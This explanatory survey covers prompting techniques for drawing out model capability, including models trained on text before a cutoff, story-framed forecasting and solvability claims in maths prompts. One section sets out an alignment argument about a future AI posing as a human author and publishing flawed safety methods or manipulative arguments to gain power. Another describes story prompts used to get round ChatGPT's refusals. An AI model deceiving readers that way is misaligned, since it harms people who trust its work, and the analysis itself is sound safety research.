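Nobody can grade an article from 2050 yet, but researchers can train a model only on old text and treat everything since then as its future. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such projects, including ChronoGPT and Ranke-4B. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has versions whose training text ends at different points between 1913 and 1946.

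In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using the same loss as in perplexity but averaged over bytes instead of tokens. The loss should be lower for events the model could predict. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

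Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with their own model, TypewriterLM, on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around the model's cutoff, while it stayed fairly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training data probably covered all the events.

Some of that rise may come from unfamiliar wording. When the same researchers rewrote a test of everyday common sense in an older style, TypewriterLM's score went up from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A description of a 1965 event contains new words as well as new facts, so these surprise scores may underestimate what an old model can predict.

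Leaks create the opposite error. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because later documents entered its training data with the wrong dates or with modern notes added. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series of volumes that the library had dated by its first issue. Such leaks were rare in their tests, with at most 0.9% of later events recalled even under a generous standard. But even rare leaks matter to a researcher looking for a single great discovery, because one leaked page could produce an apparent success.

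The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described steamships, railroads and penny novels when asked about the year 2026. It also predicted that a second world war was unlikely, despite the leaked details. Hubinger and colleagues would expect a model to put together a future like this from what people in its own time wrote.

Predicting discoveries would be closer to writing the 2050 article. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained on old text can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no success on any of these.

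Their nearest result is in programming, which did not exist in 1930. Given some example Python programs, the old models solved a few new problems, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie is a weak model by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what a stronger one could discover.

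### When the predicted author is an AI

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that the prompt could also fail because the model predicts too well. He imagined asking a model for one of his own posts from 2050. A useful post would contain ideas that nobody has had yet, so the model has to generalise well beyond its training data. But if AI is in fact going to take over the world before 2050, a model that predicts well enough will predict this too, and the most likely author of a "Wentworth" post from that year is then an AI using his name. Wentworth saw no guarantee that a model could generalise far enough to be useful without also reaching this conclusion.

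The first half of this problem is about quality. If a model does not look far enough ahead, it writes a dull essay and the user loses only some time. The second half is about safety, because an AI that wanted power might use its writing to gain it. It might publish a safety method with a hidden flaw, or an argument meant to persuade the reader to build something dangerous. The article could be original and mostly correct, so a reader who checked only its quality might trust it more.

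Predicting what a malicious superintelligence would write can produce harmful advice even if the model is neither superintelligent nor malicious. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a person trying hard to say what a malicious superintelligence would say. Nobody should follow that person's advice, even though the person is only human. They use chess to illustrate how models infer that an author is an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was evidence of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly evidence of a computer. GPT-3.5 ended one article about the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it, though its post-training may have taught it to describe itself that way.

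Moving the date closer to the present, as Wentworth recommended, leaves less time for a powerful AI to appear. It also leaves less time for people to make the discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a superintelligent AI already existing secretly and being ready to publish a fake solution to alignment. If the model thinks that people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a real one within a year, the odds that an AI wrote the article are

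0.001 / 0.0001 = 10 to 1

If the user asks for a smaller advance that people have a 1 in 10 chance of making, the odds fall to 1 to 100. So the danger depends on both the date and how much the user asks for. The danger also limits how much extra evidence can help. Signed praise from experts may rule out a novelist as the author, but a superintelligent AI could fake it, so adding more can make an AI author relatively more likely.

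Critics and supporters have proposed several ways around the problem. One suggestion, made in reply to Wentworth, was to ask for a post by somebody who had spent 30 years in a "stable, research-friendly environment", since models already write fiction set in worlds unlike ours. Wentworth answered that people in our world wrote that fiction. A model could learn to extend trends in real documents from different dates, but it has no examples to learn from of documents written in a world that is safe from AI.

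Another reply was to keep the date fixed. The model would predict one day of a researcher's work, then repeatedly predict the same day again, with the researcher starting each time with the notes from the previous round. The research would progress without the date getting closer to an AI takeover. Hubinger and colleagues point out that each round makes an AI author more probable, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work than research that took a year.

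They also consider prompts describing a world in which AI progress has stalled, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This lowers the chance that a powerful AI appears later, but not the chance that one already exists. Splitting the research into many small requests that people could plausibly fulfil lowers the chance that a malicious AI wrote the response to any one of them. But if each request independently has a probability *p* of producing text by a malicious AI, a user should expect to get such text after about 1/*p* requests.

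The risk and the benefit depend on the same ability. A model that only writes what a present-day author would write under the heading "2050" is unlikely to produce either a future AI's manipulation or a future discovery. Asking for an article from the present does not remove the risk entirely, because a full solution to alignment would also be suspicious if it appeared today.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting has an upper limit. With enough care, it might safely elicit work somewhat beyond what people would otherwise produce. But if the work is beyond anything a human society could plausibly achieve, a good predictor will almost always predict that an AI wrote it. A later critic doubted that the method was worth pursuing even below that limit. A model has to be very capable to usefully predict future research, and the critic argued that developers could get the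 same help sooner from a smaller, less dangerous model with ordinary post-training.

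## Forecasting through stories set in the future

People can check a forecast within months, which makes it easier to test than an article from 2050. *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tests whether a model forecasts better when it tells a story. Its "future narratives" are prompts for a scene set after the model's training data ends, in which a character describes events as if they had already happened.

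The two economists ran the experiment between April and June 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training cutoff for both, so the researchers could ask the models to predict events in 2022 and check the answers against what had happened. They first published the results as *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, but by July 2024 they had changed the title to a question.

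### The Academy Awards

For each of five awards at the March 2022 ceremony, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win, considering "the buzz around the nominees" and patterns from earlier years. The narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television. The presenter reads out the same nominees, and the scene ends with the announcement of the winner. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times on each model, for 100 trials per prompt and model. The table gives the share of trials that named the real winner.

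| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture (*Coda*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on the acting awards, which have five nominees each, and 10% of the time on Best Picture, which has ten. GPT-4 did worse than chance on three awards when asked directly, and was almost perfect on three when it told a story.

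### How much of the gain is willingness to answer

GPT-4 often avoided the direct question. On Best Actor, it declined to choose in 48 trials and named several people in another 26, and all 74 count as misses in the table. In the remaining 26 trials it named Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times. So when it did commit to one name, it was right

19 / 26 = 73%

of the time. The story produced 97 single names, all of them Smith. If it had made GPT-4 answer more often without changing its preferences, it should have produced about 0.73 × 97 = 71 correct answers. By this estimate, willingness to answer accounts for 52 of the 78 points gained, or two-thirds. The estimate is rough, because with only 26 answers the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%.

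Willingness to answer explains much less of the gain on Best Actress. Asked directly, GPT-4 declined 40 times and named Kristen Stewart 26 times, Olivia Colman 20 times and Chastain, the winner, 13 times. It was right in 13 of 59 single picks, or 22%, hardly better than guessing. If it had answered every time at that rate, it would have been right 22 times, but with the story it was right 42 times. The story seems to have changed which nominee GPT-4 favoured, as Stewart dropped to second place at 24%.

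The figures for the other two acting awards are incomplete. On Supporting Actress, GPT-4 declined 43 times and named DeBose in 35 of the other 57 trials, so it was right in at least 61% of its single picks. On Supporting Actor, the paper reports 34% for multiple picks and refusals, which could be the total or the figure for each. GPT-4 was right in 38% of its single picks if 34% is the total, and in 78% if it is the figure for each.

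Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had made ChatGPT less likely to make predictions, since its rules restricted uses such as tailored medical and financial advice. In their medical example, GPT-4 refused to tell a user what might cause a headache and blood in the urine. When they instead asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play in which a patient describes similar symptoms, the doctor in the scene suggested an infection, kidney stones or cancer.

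They also consider whether storytelling itself improves prediction, but concede that they can't separate the two explanations because they studied only OpenAI's models. A direct prompt that demanded exactly one name would have helped, but they didn't use one. Naming two strong contenders is a reasonable reply to the question they asked.

### A hundred trials of one ceremony

Running a prompt 100 times shows how consistently a model gives an answer, but the researchers had only five outcomes to check, all from the same ceremony. Suppose a favourite has a 60% chance of winning and a model names that person every time. The model will score 100% if the favourite wins and 0% otherwise, and neither score is much evidence of its skill.

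A fairer comparison treats the name each prompt produced most often as its single forecast. By that measure, GPT-4 was already right about Smith and DeBose when asked directly, and the story changed neither forecast. The story clearly improved one of the five forecasts, turning Best Actress from wrong to right. It may have done the same for Supporting Actor, depending on how many direct trials named Kotsur's rivals.

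GPT-4 seems to have had useful information about the acting awards, since blind guessing would get all four right only once in 625 attempts. Some of that information came from the prompts, which listed the nominees the Academy announced in February 2022, after the model's training cutoff. But both prompts included the list, so the list can't explain the difference between their results.

A story that ends with an announcement has to name one winner, which narrows the spread of answers whether or not the favourite is right. For Supporting Actor, GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons in 21% of direct trials and 83% of stories, and Simmons lost. For Best Actress, it favoured Stewart in direct trials and Colman in stories, each more than two-thirds of the time, and both lost. The effect resembles that of a low temperature setting, which made chess models keep playing their most common move. The story format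 also hides uncertainty, because the presenter in the scene can only read out a name, while a good forecaster who gave Smith a 75% chance would say so.

### Whether GPT-4 already knew the winners

If GPT-4's training data covered the ceremony, the story may only have made the model repeat that data. To check this, Pham and Cunningham asked about facts from 2022 that they thought nobody could predict from older text. These were the last four teams in the US college basketball championship and its winner, the winning lottery numbers on several dates, and the highest-grossing films from January to April. Both models failed every test with both kinds of prompt.

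The failures make it unlikely that the models were looking up answers online. The researchers also finished the Oscar trials on May 4, 2023, about a week before OpenAI began offering web search to subscribers. The failures are also evidence against extensive training on news from 2022. Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) report further evidence against such training in *Global-Liar*. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 to judge 300 true and false statements from after September 2021, and the models were markedly less accurate than on older statements.

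None of this rules out a small leak, since OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a little text from after the stated cutoff. The 2022 ceremony received enormous coverage because Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock on stage, so a few articles could have been enough to reveal who won Best Actor. The lottery test is especially weak, since even a model trained on that year's news might not reproduce the numbers.

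A repeat of the experiment in May 2024 is more informative. By then GPT-4's training data ran to December 2023 and included the results. GPT-4 named Smith in every trial with both prompts. It named Chastain in 93% of direct trials and 100% of stories, and *Coda* as Best Picture in 2% of direct trials and 100% of stories.

If GPT-4 had known all the winners in 2023, its stories then should also have named *Coda* and Chastain nearly every time. They did so in 18% and 42% of trials respectively, so the model probably did not know those two results. But the Best Picture figures show that a story prompt can elicit a memorised fact when a direct question does not. So a leak would also produce a large gap between the two prompts, and the gap alone can't show that the model was forecasting.

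GPT-3.5 provides the best evidence that no leak was needed to predict Best Actor. In May 2024, it named Smith in every trial with both prompts, although its training data reportedly ended in January 2022, still two months before the ceremony. The story was therefore unnecessary by then. Pham and Cunningham note that Smith was a strong contender throughout 2021. However, reported cutoffs are not always reliable. In late 2023, The Decoder's *ChatGPT might have been updated with more recent information* described users finding that ChatGPT knew about events after its stated cutoff, though this was months after the original experiment.

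### Inflation and unemployment

Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment rates from September 2021 to the middle of 2022. Both models refused every direct request. Only the stories produced forecasts, so there are no direct forecasts to compare them with.

In one story, an unnamed economist told undergraduates the inflation figures. GPT-4's 100 answers for a given month included the actual rate in only four of the months. In another story, the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. His figures covered the actual rate more often, partly because they varied so much. For October 2021, only a month after the cutoff, the middle 90% of his answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. A range that wide can include the actual rate and still not be very useful. In eight months, the actual rate was among the outliers.

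Powell's answers were closer to a University of Michigan survey of consumers' inflation expectations than to actual inflation. That would make sense if GPT-4 was drawing on what people believed in 2021. The answers were also about as uncertain one month ahead as eleven months ahead, whereas forecasters are normally surer about the next month.

GPT-4's unemployment forecasts were better. The figures it gave Powell to say were close together, their median followed the decline over the year, and their range included the actual rate in every month. But unemployment was already falling before the cutoff, and the researchers did not check whether continuing that trend would have done as well.

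Accuracy improved when the prompt attributed the text to Powell instead of an unnamed economist, but the change of name may not be the cause. Powell's prompt also dated the speech to October 2022, while the economist's prompt gave the lecture no date.

In a third version, the researchers added to Powell's prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the US and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. GPT-4's median inflation forecast fell, moving further from the truth, even though a fuel embargo should push it up. Its unemployment forecasts also got worse. If the story had led GPT-4 to work out what would happen in 2022, a true and relevant fact about that year should have improved its forecasts.

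Some of the inflation errors may have occurred because the prompts did not make clear which measure was meant. In the May 2024 repeat, GPT-4's stories gave the correct unemployment rate in every trial but still got inflation wrong, even though its training data included the figures. Pham and Cunningham point out that inflation has several common measures and that their prompts did not specify one.

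### A test on newer models

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tried a similar method on far more events. The main test used twelve models and 334 questions on politics, economics, sport and other subjects from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' stated cutoffs all came before the questions opened. Lu gave each model the same news summaries with both prompts.

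The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to weigh the evidence step by step. The narrative prompt asked for a film script set the day after the outcome was due. In the script, the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and give the probability that their models, described as "NEVER wrong", had assigned to it. The table gives the Brier scores of six of the language models (lower is better).

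| Model | Direct | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1542 | 0.1842 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1798 | 0.2689 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1883 | 0.1940 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.1871 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1947 | 0.2415 |

The story made eleven of the twelve models worse. Qwen3-235B improved, but by a small enough amount to be chance. On a second set of 130 questions, ten of the twelve did worse with the story.

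The comparison is not entirely fair to stories. Lu limited the script to 150 words, while the direct prompt invited a long analysis that started from how often similar events happen. A model that reasons in its reply had much less room to do so in the script. But o3 can reason before it starts the script, and it lost more accuracy than most. The script's rules may also have confused the models by requiring a probability for something the characters already knew. With the script prompt, the two Claude models in the study assigned probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

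Lu's results fit the idea that the original gain came largely from reducing refusals. The newer models generally answered direct questions, so the story format prevented few refusals and made the forecasts worse. Lu also warns that people who use fiction to get around a model's refusals may get less accurate answers. No published study appears to have repeated the Oscar design across many events with a direct prompt that requires a single answer.

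### What improved AI forecasting by 2026

AI forecasting has improved greatly since 2023 without using stories. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that GPT-4's forecasts in a live 2023 tournament were not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question, and that larger models, news retrieval and combining several models' forecasts later raised accuracy.

In 2025 it was unclear how far models still trailed experts. Lu reported that professional forecasters were far ahead of o3, but compared their median Brier score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's average, 0.1352. The professionals' average was 0.1573 on the 157 questions they answered, so the comparison does not show that they were better. That November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on the ForecastBench test.

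By July 2026 several systems had reached that level, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

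The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises another objection, that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

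Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving professionals and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last two leads are too small to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

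The remaining gap depends on the contest. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus tournament in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. He says researchers still need to test conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

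Metaculus also runs its own bots, which share one prompt but use different models and search tools, so differences in their scores don't come from the prompt's wording. Wilson's analysis of the spring season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, compared eight models at a standard and a higher level of reasoning. All eight did better at the higher level, and GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. More elaborate scaffolds also helped. The best bot with the shared prompt came 2nd of 96 in mid-2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, after other builders had learned to get more from similar models.

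That shared prompt does include a little storytelling. Before giving a probability, the model briefly describes one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could be yes, while GPT-4's Oscar scenes needed only one ending. Wilson does not report how much this step contributes.

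## Telling the model that an unsolved problem can be solved

When someone asks a language model to prove a famous conjecture, the model often recognises it, replies that nobody has proved it, offers some partial progress and stops. That reply is honest and usually correct, but the user doesn't find out whether the model could have found a proof. Some people therefore tell the model that a solution exists (a solvability claim), so that "this problem is open" is no longer an acceptable answer.

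Unlike an authorship claim, a solvability claim describes the problem and not the model. It can help mainly by making the model try, or try for longer:

P(solved) = P(serious attempt) × P(solved | serious attempt)

Suppose a model seriously attempts 10% of hard problems and solves 20% of those, or 2% overall. A prompt that made it seriously attempt every problem could raise this to 20% without adding any skill. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model may skip the problems it is least likely to solve.

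### How soon models give up

Many mathematicians have seen models try to "wriggle out" of looking for a new proof by pointing to people's failed attempts, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured how long models keep trying. They gave seven AI agents 50 mathematical research problems. Forty had stayed open until 2026, when people or AI systems solved them, and ten were still open. The agents had three hours for each problem and no web access in the main test. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The problem files did not indicate whether a problem was open, though a model could still recognise a famous one.

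In the normal runs, the session ended when the agent stopped. In a second set of runs, whenever the agent stopped, software resumed the session with a message giving the time left, the state of the agent's submission and some concrete work to try. The table shows how many of the 40 solved problems each model got, and the median time it spent on all 50.

| Model | Solved, normal run | Solved, told to continue | Minutes used, normal run | Minutes used, told to continue |
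|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 7 | 3.1 | 180.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 | 1.7 | 180.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 | 30.3 | 179.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 90.0 | 180.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 22.2 | 179.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 180.1 | 180.0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped after about 18 seconds of the 180 minutes allowed. Telling it to continue helped, but in 41 of the 50 runs it stopped using its tools and usually kept repeating that no progress was possible until the software ended the attempt.

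The three models that stopped soonest gained the most, which suggests that they had some unused ability. But the numbers are small. Each model had only one try per problem, and GLM-5.3 went from two solutions to none. Three of GPT-6.1-sol's seven solutions were for problems that an OpenAI model had already solved, or whose solutions appeared before its training cutoff. Across all the runs without live web access, 44 of the 53 solutions were for the same three easier problems, which people had solved with short constructions.

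As Yao and colleagues describe it, the message to continue did not include a claim that the problem could be solved. The models that improved did so with more time and some suggestions for how to use it.

*AutoformBench* (2026) tests persistence on problems known to have solutions. Nine models had to prove 341 known results from university courses and other mathematical texts in Lean. If an agent reported failure after using only a small part of its budget, the software rejected the report and made it continue. GPT-6 Astra gave up early on 13 problems and went on to prove 12 of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave up early on 199 and proved 41. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up early on 134 and proved none, so it seems to have given up early only on problems it could not solve.

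The agents had the source texts in their workspace, and Gemini consulted them on 330 of the 341 problems. It therefore had good reason to believe that proofs existed, but it still gave up early on more than half of the problems. Even with the rule in place, the models gave up in 1,327 of their 1,369 failed runs and used up the budget in the other 42. Writing a known proof in Lean is a different task from finding an unknown one, but these results make it doubtful that a solvability claim is enough to keep a model working.

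### The cycle double cover prompt

The best-known solvability claim is in the prompt that OpenAI used in July 2026 to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph. The outlines of the cube's six faces are loops, and every edge belongs to exactly two of them. Several mathematicians proposed in the 1970s that every finite graph without a bridge has a collection of loops in which each line belongs to exactly two. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut off part of the graph. No loop can include a bridge, because after crossing it there is no other way back.

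OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* gives the full prompt, which is about two pages long. The prompt first defines the terms and states exactly what a solution must prove. It lists results that do not count, such as proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to some size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture.

The solvability claim is one sentence: "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." OpenAI was not lying to the model, because it worded the claim as an assumption, but it could not have known the assumption was true. The model can also infer from the sentence that it should look for a proof and not a counterexample, since an affirmative proof rules out a counterexample.

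Other instructions forbid the usual ways of stopping early. The model must not answer that the problem is open, search the web to find out whether it is, or explain why it is difficult. It must spend at least eight hours on the problem "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

Much of the prompt is about organising the work. The model could run up to 64 agents at once, and OpenAI told it to start them on very different approaches. The model had to keep most of them from knowing which approach currently looked best, so that they would not all adopt it. It also had to keep a list of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea. If an approach came to depend on an unproved statement as hard as the conjecture, the model had to mark that approach as blocked and return to it only with a new idea.

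Finally, OpenAI required adversarial checking. Some agents had to check every candidate proof for specific errors, such as a route that uses the same line twice and so is not a real loop, or an argument that implicitly assumes the conjecture. The model had to reject any claim that a missing step was "routine".

The instructions are partly inconsistent. OpenAI tells the model to report its strongest partial result if no proof passes checking, but later forbids it to return any partial result.

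The prompt doesn't praise the model or call it superhuman, a genius or even an expert, although Scientific American summed up the trick as telling the AI to believe in itself. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that most of the prompt is "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort".

#### The run and the proof

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model finished in just under an hour with 64 agents, though the prompt demanded eight hours. That could still be up to 64 hours of combined work. The demand cannot have helped by making the run last eight hours, but it may have stopped the model from giving up in the first few minutes.

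The proof is short, and OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* sets it out in less than three pages. Earlier results had shown that it is enough to consider graphs in which exactly three lines meet at every point. Mathematicians had also shown in the 1970s how to label each line in such a graph with a string of three bits, not all zero, so that the three labels at every point add up to zero. (Each bit is added separately, and 1 + 1 = 0.)

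The new step replaces each label with a pair of three-bit strings, chosen so that at any point a given string appears either twice or not at all. The lines whose pair includes 101, for example, form separate loops, because either two of them or none meet at each point. The loops for all eight strings together cover every line exactly twice, because every line has two strings.

Suitable pairs are easy to find around a single point, but the two ends of a line may require different pairs. The proof expresses the requirement that the two ends agree as a system of linear equations and shows that it always has a solution.

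The mathematician Thomas Bloom said the proof could have been found in the 1980s, and traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI did not cite. According to The Decoder, he suspects that a person would have tried the most natural labelling, seen it fail and moved on, whereas an AI "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations". If he is right, the model needed persistence more than exceptional insight, and the prompt suited the problem well. But this is one success, and OpenAI published the prompt without saying how many other prompts or runs had failed.

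### Successes with shorter prompts

A short prompt can be enough. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro Problem 1196 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős defined a score for these sets and conjectured that the maximum score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set get larger. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model proved this in response to a single prompt.

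A commenter copied the prompt into *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum thread started by pr337h4m. The prompt is a few sentences long, apart from the problem. Price told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of whether it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. The model reasoned for 80 minutes.

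Like OpenAI's prompt, the short prompt bans searching and requires a complete answer. It also calls the problem a test, which hints that the problem has a solution, because test questions normally do. But the prompt never states this, and it lets the model try to either prove or disprove the statement. It has no instructions about using multiple agents, working for a minimum time or checking the answer.

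The mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had previously worked on problem 1196 began with the same standard moves, and that the model took a different route. It used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Jared Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture himself, called the raw output "quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. Price's short prompts did not always work so quickly. He wrote that another Erdős problem took more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

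Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* similarly describes the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as the result of "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, complained that OpenAI had not released the prompts behind ten other proofs it announced in August. He also quoted a line that Anthropic had used when searching for weaknesses in cryptography, "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", with which Anthropic asked for an ambitious result without promising that one existed.

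Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tried a simple prompt on a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol each conjecture with its paper and asked for "a sustained attempt to prove or refute" it, but also let the model answer that the conjecture was unresolved. The model proposed 33 proofs and 49 counterexamples, covering 41% of the sample, and between 80% and 85% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. No expert checked them, and many of the conjectures were probably obscure. But the model proposed these answers when it was free to say "unresolved", so a simple request is often enough to get an attempt.

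### Which parts of the long prompt matter

No one appears to have published a test of the cycle double cover prompt with and without its claim that the problem can be solved, or with any other part removed. Other studies give some evidence about its parts, but on different problems.

Persistence has the best support. In *AutoformBench*, rejecting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's early reports of failure raised its total from 141 proofs to 180. Lowering the reasoning setting reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's total from 201 of the 341 results to 114, but Claude Fable 5 proved 181 at both settings. Asking for effort also improved essays and reports in Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiments, but a longer or more detailed proof can still be wrong.

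The evidence on banning web searches is mixed. Jenne and colleagues allowed searches in their first round but banned them in later rounds, because some responses seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on solving the problem. They did not test the effect of this change separately. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max 82 open problems in mathematics and physics with and without web access. An AI judge counted five as solved in both conditions, and found 68 substantial partial results with web access and 59 without. A ban makes it easier to tell whether a success is new. When Yao and colleagues allowed live web access, 167 of the 181 solutions came from attempts in which the agent had opened a page containing or linked to a published solution.

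Trying varied approaches looks helpful, but the evidence comes from individual cases. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) reports that an AI system spent eight hours trying harder at one approach to a problem, then found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes of an intervention that made it consider what kind of problem it was facing. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a similar fault in its own team of agents, which often kept trying to patch one gap in a proof without getting closer to a solution. OpenAI's rule about blocked approaches addresses this fault. These cases suggest that asking a model to work for more hours could be useless if it spends them on the wrong idea.

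*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes proofs and another checks them for errors. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a counterexample in combinatorics after five hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on its own gave an incomplete answer. Liu works on these systems and selected the examples, and the systems may have had more computing time than the model alone.

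So the effect of the solvability claim cannot be separated from the effects of the agents, the time and the checking. The claim may have been essential, because a model that answers "this is open" never starts its 64 agents. It may also have added nothing, since the ban on that answer and the demand for eight hours of work also push the model to attempt the problem. Running the prompt many times with and without the claim, on the same computing budget, could settle this.

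### How many attempts fail

Published successes are weak evidence of a prompt's reliability unless the failures are published too. Bloom pointed out that AI companies work on many open problems at once and report only the ones they solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls its ten results "a selection". The company said each had cost less than $2,000, but as Willison noted, it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

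Some releases do state how many problems were attempted. Liu reports that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 came from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen. In an earlier study of 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open problems on its own. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems from the First Proof challenge and judged at least five of its attempts likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). People had suggested strategies to retry and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts.

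These success rates are not comparable because the problems differ in difficulty and the models differ in strength. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* argues for a fixed set of open problems that could serve as a "denominator" for AI's results. Agents could work for up to 12 hours on the 82 problems collected by Li and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 14.0% solved, averaged over four AI judges.

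#### What the model expects to solve

A user who wants to call a problem solvable only when that is likely to be true might ask the model which problems it can solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this approach with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (the study of curved spaces using calculus) that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It attempted all of them over the next three weeks.

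The researchers removed 13 entries. Eight had been solved before the model made its forecasts, and the other five turned out to be unclear or badly stated. These are the results for the remaining 87 problems.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
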